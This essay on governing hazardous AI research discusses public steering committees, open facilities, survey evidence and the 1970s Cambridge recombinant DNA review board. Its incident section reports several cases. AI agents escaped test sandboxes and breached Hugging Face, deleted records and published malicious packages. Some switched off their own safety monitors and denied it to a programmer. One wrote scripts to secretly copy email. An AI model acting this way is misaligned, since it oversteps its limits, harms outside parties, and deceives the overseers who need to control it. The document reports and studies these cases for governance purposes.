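# Public steering committees and open facilities for governing dangerous AI research

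## What would it mean to open an AI laboratory and let outsiders steer it?

Public steering committees and open facilities are two ideas for governing dangerous research in artificial intelligence (AI). A steering committee is a standing group that helps decide which research an organisation does and under what conditions. A public steering committee has members from outside the organisation. An open facility is a laboratory or data centre where outsiders can inspect work in progress, without waiting for a publication. A laboratory that combined the two would let outsiders watch its research and partly direct it.

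Hardly any AI research works like this now. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, choose their own experiments and decide how much to tell the public about them. The proposals cover only hazardous AI research, meaning training runs, experiments or tests that could seriously harm people outside the organisation doing them.

### How developers make a frontier model

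Staff begin developing a model by testing ideas about its design, data and training in small research experiments, and keep what works. In a training run, many thousands of specialised chips then process a vast body of text and other data, and adjust billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model predicts that data well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. More training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Developers now train many models to work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by writing code and operating other software.

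Before the public can use the model, staff test it, including for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They also use it inside the company during this period, often to work on the code for its successors. Finally, the company releases the model through a website or a paid API, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Outside testers have mostly been brought in just before release, but research can do harm at several earlier points. During reinforcement learning, an agent already acts on real computers. During evaluations, a company has reason to switch off some protections to find the limits of a model's abilities. When a company uses AI systems internally, they could speed up the development of further AI systems beyond anyone's ability to check the results. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon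 among the companies whose safety policies identify this last risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers in open-source AI projects now comment on new code much less often than they used to. It also raises the question of who can stop an unsafe development loop, and on what basis.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* supplements the AI Futures Project's proposal for a treaty between the United States and China. It would separate data centres that only run approved models from those that allow training and experiments, and it treats the second kind as much more dangerous.

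### The incidents of 2026

Until recently this was mostly an argument about the future. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test computers and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that no customer data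 was affected.

The timing of these events bears directly on who should decide. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After a security incident on 5 July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders of that response had not understood the significance of what their colleagues had seen. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. It had found out by the time of a public statement on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

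OpenAI employees made every decision to continue the test, and a company with no part in it suffered much of the harm. But an outside committee might not have interpreted the June alert any better, since OpenAI's own specialists knew the system and still misjudged it.

Other developers reported similar cases. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four in which models under evaluation had reached real systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how in one case a model downloaded a business's user data and deleted records, and in another a model published a malicious software package that real systems installed. Meta also reported a case. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents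 showed signs of deception during safety tests*. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

AI agents have also caused trouble during ordinary internal work. On 3 October an OpenAI agent on a coding job switched off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later another removed its own monitor and denied it to the programmer, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email.

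None of this was a catastrophe, and some of the published figures need to be read with care. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted a record 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, but it counts reported incidents, and people report more when a subject is in the news. The evidence that risk differs between stages is stronger. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran in the set-up of the public ChatGPT product, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so a check on the released product would have missed most of the danger.

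### Seeing and deciding

Proposals to "open up" AI laboratories often fail to distinguish what outsiders can see from what they can decide. Outsiders may see only publications and finished models, or they may visit the site, read internal records such as test logs and minutes, or follow experiments as they happen.

A steering committee's decision rights are the things its rules allow it to do. The weakest is the right to be informed. A committee may also have the right to advise, to require an answer to its advice, to set conditions on the work, or to stop it. The grid below classifies some familiar arrangements by both measures, grouping the five decision rights into three columns.

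| What outsiders can see | Be informed or advise | Require an answer or set conditions | Stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and finished models | Open-weight release; companies testing each other's public models | | |
| The site, on a visit | Guided tour | | Government inspection to enforce a ban |
| Records | One-off audit | Committee that reviews decisions to withhold findings | Board with a veto, working from management's papers |
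| Work in progress | Embedded evaluator | Steering committee in an open facility | Steering committee with a stop right, in an open facility |

An open-weight release lets outsiders study a model extensively, but it gives them no say over the model's training or release, because the training is over and nobody can recall the published weights.

A one-off audit examines the records in more depth, but the company usually sets its scope. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warning signs of May and June.

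Few designs fall in the middle of the grid. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes one for findings that may be too dangerous to publish. The lead researcher would have to submit any decision to withhold findings to a committee that includes a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and at least one outside expert, though a company could use its own safety team in place of the expert where the knowledge is proprietary. For the most serious claims, the committee would have standing members and keep minutes. It could refuse to approve the secrecy but would have no say over whether the experiment took place.

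A board with a veto has strong formal power, but it can stop only what it hears about. In early July 2026, even the people running OpenAI's security response lacked the full picture, so a board that relied on their briefings would have lacked it too. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. This live access may let them see trouble early, but they may still have no right to do anything except report it. The case for combining openness with steering is that each would make up for the other's weakness.

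Governments could also have strong power to stop research while seeing little of it. Under one option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, states would ban large-scale AI research and enforce the ban through declarations of computing power and physical inspections. Inspectors would not need to read any company's algorithms.

### Community groups and peer groups

A committee's members matter as much as its powers. Members of a community group are chosen because they bear the risk of the research, not for their technical expertise. The best-known example is the citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s. An AI laboratory's community is harder to locate. In July, for example, the people exposed were the staff and users of a company whose only connection to the test was the data it hosted.

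A peer group consists of researchers or organisations that do similar work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal evaluations on each other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this exercise as a demonstration that competitors can cooperate on safety. Peers can spot a reckless experiment that a lay member would miss. But they also share an interest in keeping the whole industry lightly regulated, which a community group may not have.

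Calling a steering group a "community" or "peer" group doesn't guarantee its independence. A commenter on *Principles for the AGI race*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggested judging a risky decision by how many people without conflicts of interest had thought carefully about it, how diverse they were, and how much they agreed. A community group whose members depend on the laboratory for jobs would fail that test, as would a peer group made up of the laboratory's business partners.

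### Open facilities and open-source AI

An open facility lets people observe how a model is made, and it can still keep the weights secure. The word "open" causes confusion here because in AI it usually refers to sharing the product. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers to follow earlier disputes about who should receive a model once it exists, including those over OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-2 in stages and then to offer GPT-3 only through a platform it controlled.

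Sharing a model is also different from sharing decisions about it. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that people use "democratising AI" in four senses: wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits, and wider participation in governance. The last can conflict with the others. A fair public process might conclude that a company should not release a certain model, and so restrict development. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports the same tension among its participants, who wanted community governance of open models but could not settle whether it is compatible with open-source norms, which allow anyone to use the code.

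Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the idea, found in much of the public debate, that we must choose between a few powerful laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. An open facility with secret weights would be neither, although the company would still possess the model.

### Where the proposal comes from

No single text sets out the whole proposal. Part of it comes from biology, mainly from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who works on gene drives, genetic changes that spread a chosen trait through a wild population. A gene drive released in one place may affect people elsewhere who never agreed to it. Esvelt told MIT Technology Review that such a technology must be "community-guided from the beginning", because asking the public about a finished product is meaningless. With two social scientists, he started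 a project in which competing scientists would publish their plans before carrying them out. Esvelt (2017) argued for this approach in *Open until dangerous* on the grounds that small teams of specialists cannot reliably foresee the consequences of their own work, and that the present system punishes those who share plans early enough for others to object.

Esvelt's advice on AI has been more conventional. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan recommended to the US government that developers invite people to probe models for biological dangers, rigorously evaluate the models before deployment and check who their customers are. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, including Esvelt, addressed the danger of publishing weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). In *What it means to be raised by AI*, a 2026 podcast from Pioneers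 of AI, he argued that people should be vetted before they put the riskiest biological questions to a model, and that their queries should be logged. These are controls on who may use a model. Others have to argue for extending community guidance from biology to AI laboratories.

Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early case for steering AI research by committee in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They argued that a committee drawn from several institutions would be less likely than a single institution to run a grave risk, by accident or on purpose. Its members would pool their knowledge, and all of them would care about a danger to everybody, while one member's private ambitions would matter only to that member. Critch and Krueger suggested letting any member of a diverse committee start a shutdown. They also warned that members may collude against the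 public, fall into groupthink, or each assume that somebody else is watching the obvious danger.

Total research transparency, a proposal to make nearly all frontier AI research immediately visible to the public while keeping the weights secret, comes closest to both opening a laboratory and letting outsiders steer it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence and written by someone who works at METR, endorses the proposal and quotes its central bargain. The American and Chinese governments would see all of each other's research and, if they disliked something, "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Residents, users and rival researchers could read almost everything, run their own experiments and protest in public, but they would have no right to make decisions.

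## Why should outsiders have a say in dangerous AI research?

Total research transparency would let the public read nearly everything and decide nothing. Anyone who wants outsiders to steer the research as well needs a further argument. Advocates of community guidance, transparency and outside audits have each supplied parts of one, and together the parts make five premises:

1. Hazardous AI research endangers people who cannot opt out of it, so whether to do it is a civic decision and not a matter of individual consent.
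2. Developers have conflicts of interest and race one another, so they should not be the only judges of the risk.
3. Early research choices narrow later ones, so a review at release comes too late.
4. More people looking at the research will find more of its errors.
5. Oversight without access to the work is empty.

The conclusion is that outsiders should see hazardous research as it happens and help make decisions about it. Someone could accept several of the premises and still reject one of the conclusion's two parts.

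### Risks that people cannot refuse

Doctors who test a new drug ask each volunteer for informed consent, and anyone who dislikes the risks can stay out of the trial. Individual consent cannot work when nobody can stay out. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a plan to release genetically altered mice on two American islands. It compares the release to infrastructure and compulsory public health measures, which nobody can provide for some residents without providing them for many. Whether, when and how to go ahead are therefore "questions of civic governance rather than informed consent".

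Under this principle, residents can claim a fair process in which their interests count, but they do not each get a veto. When a town votes to build a dam, the residents who voted against it get the dam too.

The principle applies only partly to hazardous AI research. The staff and users of Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's test in July 2026, since nobody had told them about it. But the island team meant to change everyone's surroundings, whereas OpenAI meant its test to affect nobody outside the company. Societies routinely let people impose small risks of accident on strangers, by driving or running chemical plants, and rely on safety law and compensation instead of asking the strangers first. So the principle applies most strongly where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate. The public has a much weaker claim to a say in an experiment that might at worst expose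 some passwords than in one that might end in a system nobody can control.

An island has a population and a board of health, but an AI system that could reach any computer on the internet would put almost everybody at risk. Elected governments already represent almost all of these "residents." Millions of people vote for a legislature and can remove its members, whereas they could neither elect nor remove a committee of twenty people.

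Defenders of committees could reply that a legislature has no time to review individual experiments and can hand the task to a committee, with powers that it defines and can take back. The committee would then get its authority from elected government, so the objection would only restrict how a committee is set up. It is less convincing to argue that voters don't trust politicians with this subject, because a high trust score in a poll is a poor source of authority. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, against 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. But technology companies scored 61% in the same poll, so the same reasoning would also justify leaving the companies in charge.

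### Conflicts of interest and racing

A developer keeps most of the profit from a successful experiment but suffers only part of the harm from a disastrous one. Competition makes this worse. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes how it rewards companies and states for putting speed, capability and market share before caution. Governments may then weaken safeguards to attract investment and talent.

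People close to the industry have long recognised the problem. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and held a workshop for the same group. They asked what stood in the way of better safety practices. Participants answered that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors did the same. They also cited the belief that "if we do not get there first, a less responsible actor will". Every developer can believe this about the others at once, and each one's haste gives the rest a reason to hurry.

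Companies have some incentive to be careful, because an accident can drive away customers and draw scrutiny from regulators, and a global catastrophe would hurt their staff too. But these incentives don't cover harm to strangers or harm that nobody can trace to the company.

A harder objection is that a committee at one company does nothing to stop the race. It slows down the developer responsible enough to accept it, and a less careful rival may take the lead. The only good answer is to put the same duty on all the leading developers, so companies' conflicts of interest are a better argument for a common rule than for a voluntary committee. How to make companies obey such a rule is a separate problem. Conflicts of interest also don't show that the public should be the judge, since a regulator or a court is independent of the company too, and committee members can have interests of their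 own.

### Choices made before release

The idea that review at release comes too late combines two claims. The first is that research can do harm before anyone releases a product, which the intrusion into Hugging Face has proved. The second is that early choices limit what anyone can change later.

Buchthal and colleagues support this second claim, which they make about genetic engineering, with experience from infrastructure projects. A project can take many forms at first, and a few early decisions determine which one it takes. In democracies, those decisions tend to go better when the community contributes early. Whether this also holds for AI depends on how hard AI research is to reverse.

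AI systems are in some ways easy to change after they are built. A company can retrain a model, or withdraw one that it offers only through its own servers, much faster than a town can move a dam. Most ideas also fail in small experiments, so a committee that reviewed them all would spend most of its time on work that would be abandoned anyway. An early review also has less information about what the system will be able to do.

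Other choices become expensive to undo. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gives the example of a company that learns it could redesign and retrain its system so that staff could probably monitor the system's high-level thinking. Doing so would take a lot of time and money and produce a less powerful system, and the leaders think the present one is probably fine. The safer design would have been much cheaper to adopt before the training run.

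This suggests reviewing research at the few points where it becomes much more dangerous or much harder to reverse: before a large training run, before a test with safeguards switched off, and before staff start using a new model internally. In the 2023 survey, experts ranked a risk assessment before training 13th of 50 practices by average agreement. Treating internal use of a model as carefully as its public release ranked 45th, although experts favoured it on average. Since then, agents have disabled safety alerts and monitors during ordinary work inside OpenAI, which makes that low ranking harder to defend.

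### Secrecy and the value of more eyes

Kokotajlo argues more broadly against secrecy around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. When he wrote, he guessed that companies usually had a new ability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects leaders to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown, and could meanwhile use the system to automate their own research.

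A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with superhuman abilities and the wrong goals, run by people who believe it is safe. Even if the system were safe, the people running it would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

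Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Before the first test, some of its physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and concluded that it would not. He expects the arguments within an AGI project to have equally high stakes but to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

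He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify a race that the least careful developer might win. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American AGI project anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project's work even though it was hidden from Congress.

Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies disclose more about their models without releasing the weights. Once its models passed an agreed benchmark score, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also maintain a public safety case, a document explaining why the company thinks it is not endangering people, and its employees could criticise it without asking permission.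 He says he is less confident in these measures than in his diagnosis.

One commenter on the post objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could teach them a great deal. It could show rivals which line of research works, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs. Another commenter replied that one should judge the policy as a rule for the whole industry, by asking whether companies with a longer lead would really use it to work on safety. This commenter added that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the wider public can dismiss the news as hype because they have no credible source for it. According to a later comment, openness would probably increase spending on safety, but there is a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure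 would reduce it.

Both sides are guessing, and the outcome depends heavily on what a company discloses. A list of test results helps a competitor much less than a description of a training method does.

The benefit is uncertain too. Kokotajlo predicts "10x-1000x more brainpower" for checking safety cases and studying models, but this is an estimate of how many more people would be looking, and nobody knows how many more errors they would find. Biology provides some evidence that outsiders help, since island residents raised possible ecological effects that Buchthal and colleagues had missed. But OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack for a different reason. Several people had each seen part of the problem, and nobody with authority put the parts together. Thousands of outside observers would produce more reports, but someone would still have to read them and act.

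### Can lay people judge technical risk?

Outside scrutiny helps only if the outsiders can tell real dangers from imagined ones. Lay people may judge an experiment by how sinister it sounds, and so fear harmless work and overlook dangerous work. The island team suspected that many people preferred mice altered with mouse DNA alone because they mistakenly assumed that DNA never moves between distant species. The scientists corrected this assumption in meetings, but told residents that the choice was theirs whatever their reasons, because it was their environment.

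That answer is defensible for an island, but it works less well where a factual mistake could endanger outsiders. If a committee allowed an AI experiment because its members misunderstood how the safeguards worked, people who had no part in the decision could be harmed.

The usual reply is that experts should estimate how likely a harm is, and lay members should judge whether the benefit justifies it. Americans seem to want something similar. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how much of the future debate on AI policy should concern science and how much the public's values. On average, respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to values. The two jobs can't be fully separated, though, because experts also make value judgements when they decide how much evidence of danger is enough. They can also get the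 likelihood of harm wrong, as OpenAI's misjudged June alert showed.

### Oversight and access

Outsiders who cannot examine the work have to accept the developer's account of it. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to take a survey. Of the 51 who responded, 98% agreed that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them.

But their support for outsiders had limits. Letting researchers from rival companies scrutinise a model came 48th of the 50 practices. Warning the people a model would harm came 47th, and that was the closest item to the principle that people who cannot opt out deserve a say. No item let the public decide anything. The survey is now dated, and its small sample leaned towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. It still shows that these specialists saw outside scrutiny mainly as a service companies would buy from experts.

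Oversight without access has some uses. A government can enforce a ban by physical inspection, and courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens. But neither helps someone judge whether a particular experiment is safe enough to continue, which depends on the details of the safeguards and the test logs.

Access can also be inadequate if the company sets the limits, as OpenAI did for the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack. An overseer therefore needs some say over what it examines, which is already a limited right to make decisions.

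### Emergencies and delay

Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity oppose steering committees because they think design by committee is a bad way to prevent a catastrophe in the short term. They argue that a plan every faction can accept may not work, and that wide access to a system powerful enough to overwhelm the rest of the world would be even more reckless. They want everyone to share the benefits of AI and think humanity as a whole should decide its long-term future, but they see no need for a committee to manage the emergency. Some would even approve of secret research on defensive technology, provided it did not itself put people at great risk.

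That proviso is hard to satisfy. Those who hold this view admit that people who build powerful technology often wrongly believe they are not endangering the world, and an outside check exists to catch that error. The objection has more force against a committee that designs the research than against one that can only stop it. Twenty people with different opinions may never agree on how to build a safe system, but each can read a test plan and ask for any safeguard it lacks. But stopping work is a safe default only if waiting is safe. If a hostile group were close to building a dangerous system, a committee that took three months to approve a defence against it would make things worse.

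A commenter on Kokotajlo's post raised a related doubt, that no method exists for combining humanity's preferences faithfully and at scale. If a developer improvised a democratic process for choosing an AI's goals, the government might take it over, or the result might be close to random. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a public vote on the values of a superhuman AI. But whether to postpone a hacking test is a much narrower question, and boards and juries regularly settle questions of that size.

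Delay does harm even without an emergency. If AI research leads to better medicines, some patients will die because a committee slowed it down, and they can't opt out of the delay, just as Hugging Face's users couldn't opt out of the test. Eom and colleagues found Americans split on whether the potential benefits make it irresponsible not to create AI, with 35.6% agreeing, about 34% disagreeing and the rest neutral. Americans were less divided on safety rules. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, cited by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Respondents who accept slower progress in general might still reject a particular delay once they knew what harm it would do. Reviewing only hazardous research would limit that harm, since most AI research would go ahead without review.

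### Does the public want a say?

Half of the UK adults surveyed in November 2024 did not feel that current decisions about AI and its effect on their lives represented their views and values, while 27% did, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). People aged 65 to 74 were more likely to feel unrepresented (57%) than those aged 18 to 24 (40%). The survey was carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that it used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of relying on volunteers.

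The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 people, 88% of whom thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This is strong support for a power to stop AI, but one that officials would hold and that would apply to products. When asked who should be responsible for safe AI, respondents could also choose "an independent oversight committee with citizen involvement". In Northern Ireland 48% chose it, a larger share than in the other UK nations, though the sample there was small. Across the UK, the most common answers were an independent regulator and the companies themselves, at 58% each.

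A later British poll came closer to asking about participation. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* describes a survey of 2,050 people by the polling company Opinium, which Horton (2025) reported in December in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*. According to TechRound, about 52% wanted public involvement before AI enters public services, and only 20% would leave the decision to technical specialists. But a patient who has some experience to draw on when deciding whether a hospital should use an AI tool might feel less able to judge a training run.

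Americans largely want oversight of advanced AI but have no settled view about who should provide it. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, and 78% rated the importance of having the most capable AI systems "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity" at 6 or more out of 10. The researchers also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "None of the above", which the researchers interpreted as having no opinion. It could also be a rejection of the choices, which included governments, companies and partnerships but no citizens' body. Among people who picked one of those choices, more than half preferred a multinational or public-private partnership.

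Polls from 2026 also show public support for controlling AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, based on 1,007 likely voters in June, found that 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for oversight in that poll ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the pollsters described it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* warns that such attitudes are complex and that "AI" means different things to different people, and that these meanings change. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after the June poll, may also have changed some people's views.

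These surveys were about AI products, regulation or AI in public services, not about whether a citizens' committee should help direct dangerous experiments inside a company. They are good evidence that the public wants companies to answer to somebody, but weak evidence that people want to oversee the companies themselves.

### Seeing needs less justification than deciding

Outsiders should be able to see the research because more people examining it can find more flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety case can report it without having any power over the laboratory. The need for access to the work is also a reason to let outsiders inspect it, with enough control over the scope of the inspection that a company cannot hide the important part. Kokotajlo's proposals go about this far. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from many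 more people.

If early choices narrow later ones, outsiders should be involved early, but that doesn't settle what powers they should have. Conflicts of interest are a reason to give someone outside the company the power to decide, but that could be a government regulator. Of these three arguments, only the principle that people who cannot opt out of the risks should have a say gives the public itself a claim to decide, and an elected legislature might satisfy that claim better than a committee.

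So the five premises alone do not justify a committee with a right to set conditions or stop work. Its advocates have to explain who appoints the members, why the people at risk should accept them as representatives, and how the committee will avoid both ignorance and harmful delay. A small committee can review secret research and decide on it privately, without giving rivals the information that full disclosure would. But the public, unable to see the work, would have to trust the committee's account of it.

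## What happened when communities steered hazardous biology?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board of residents to advise it on whether Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) should do a new and possibly dangerous kind of genetic research there. Forty years later, scientists from MIT asked the residents of two islands off the Massachusetts coast whether and how to alter the genes of the local mice.

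The research in Cambridge went ahead under public control, but it is less clear that residents came to trust it, or that the board deserves credit for the industry that grew up afterwards. The lesson usually drawn from Cambridge is that public control built trust and let the research go ahead.

### Asilomar and the scientists' own rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing genetic material from one organism into another. In 1971 a scientist objected to a colleague's plan to insert SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. The hybrid might escape, survive and cause a new disease. The experiment never went ahead, as Park and Thacher (1977) recount in *Dealing With Experts*. Park and Thacher both belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of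 the protests against the Vietnam War.

In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments. The following February they met colleagues at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out how the research could safely resume. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of recombinant DNA regulation around Boston (Scheffler, 2025), the meeting focused on the conditions for the research rather than on whether anyone should do it.

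The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines largely on these discussions. The guidelines ranked experiments by hazard and assigned each a level of physical containment from P1 to P4. A P3 laboratory had controlled entry and low air pressure, so air flowed inwards. P4 added air locks, showers and treatment of waste and air. Researchers could also contain a hazard biologically, by using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

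Most of the people who wrote these rules expected to work under them. Park and Thacher complained that the NIH panel consisted mainly of scientists who already used the technique or planned to, and that some of its advisers had a commercial interest in it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the Asilomar group as almost entirely life scientists. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend, and Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that his presence would have improved the group's understanding of that threat. Science for the People's local chapter had no representative there either, and told the participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

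Critics are right that these biologists regulated themselves, although the biologists had also been the ones to raise the alarm, and had stopped promising experiments when no law required it. They decided how careful a laboratory should be without asking its neighbors whether they wanted it there. Some biologists wanted to keep communities out of such decisions. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee, predicted "brush fires" if communities helped decide about biohazards.

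### Harvard's laboratory and the city council

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in its existing biology building. The city's permit process required a public meeting, so in February 1976 the university placed a short classified notice in a local newspaper. The notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

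The plan became widely known because Harvard's biologists disagreed about it. One professor said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory, and another asked whether visitors might catch an infection. Some of the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the project. On 8 June a local weekly ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". One of the mayor's secretaries noticed it, and it reached the mayor.

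The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, knew little about molecular biology but had plenty of experience fighting Harvard. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem, and he later said that the universities could be very helpful if the city kept up "constant pressure" on them. Besides his political motives, he had reasons to worry about the laboratory's safety. The voters who had elected him lived close to factories in East Cambridge, and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease he caught at work. Science for the People added to his concern by warning that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre.

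The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing audiences. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, did not understand scientists' abbreviations. When a biochemist assured him that the research was safe, he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the river, where the city's sewers overflowed. He asked why Harvard could not do the work in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976).

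Vellucci's remarks about sewers and dead fish presented recombinant DNA as a matter of public health, and treating it that way allowed the council to ban the work. The city had no authority over national research policy, but Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers to prevent "causes of sickness".

At the July hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People complained at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments and let less strictly contained work continue at both universities. Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, but the group's complaint is credible because it wanted a total ban. Some accounts give the moratorium's length as six months, which is about how long the city waited for the board's advice.

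### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council also voted to set up an advisory board, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and had the city manager choose its members. They had to live in Cambridge and have no personal or professional interest in the research. Nine people joined in August: a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, an engineer, a homemaker and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who taught at Tufts University and sympathised with Science for the People. The first chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of the possible conflict of interest. In a report for the fiftieth anniversary, Cambridge Day (2026) counted only seven members but agreed that none had done biological research.

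The board met for more than four months in open and closed sessions and heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses including NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. It also held debates between supporters of rival safety rules. Members thought of themselves as a citizens' court, and asked whether scientists could show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city. Technically they could only advise, but the universities faced a complete ban if the board failed to agree on rules that the council would accept.

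In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH's. It asked for stronger safety committees inside the universities, checks for escaping organisms, studies of local health and a citywide committee to supervise all of this. It also urged the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to private industry and to keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA.

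The register shows that the members understood the evidence. In a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky explained that the NIH had concentrated on the short-term spread of organisms, while the board also worried about agents that might take years to cause disease. Only long-term studies could detect such agents, and those studies required knowing who had been exposed. Krimsky added that many safety claims rested on analogies and very little data, and that some members doubted whether tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. A specialist could have raised all these points, but the NIH's specialists had not acted on them.

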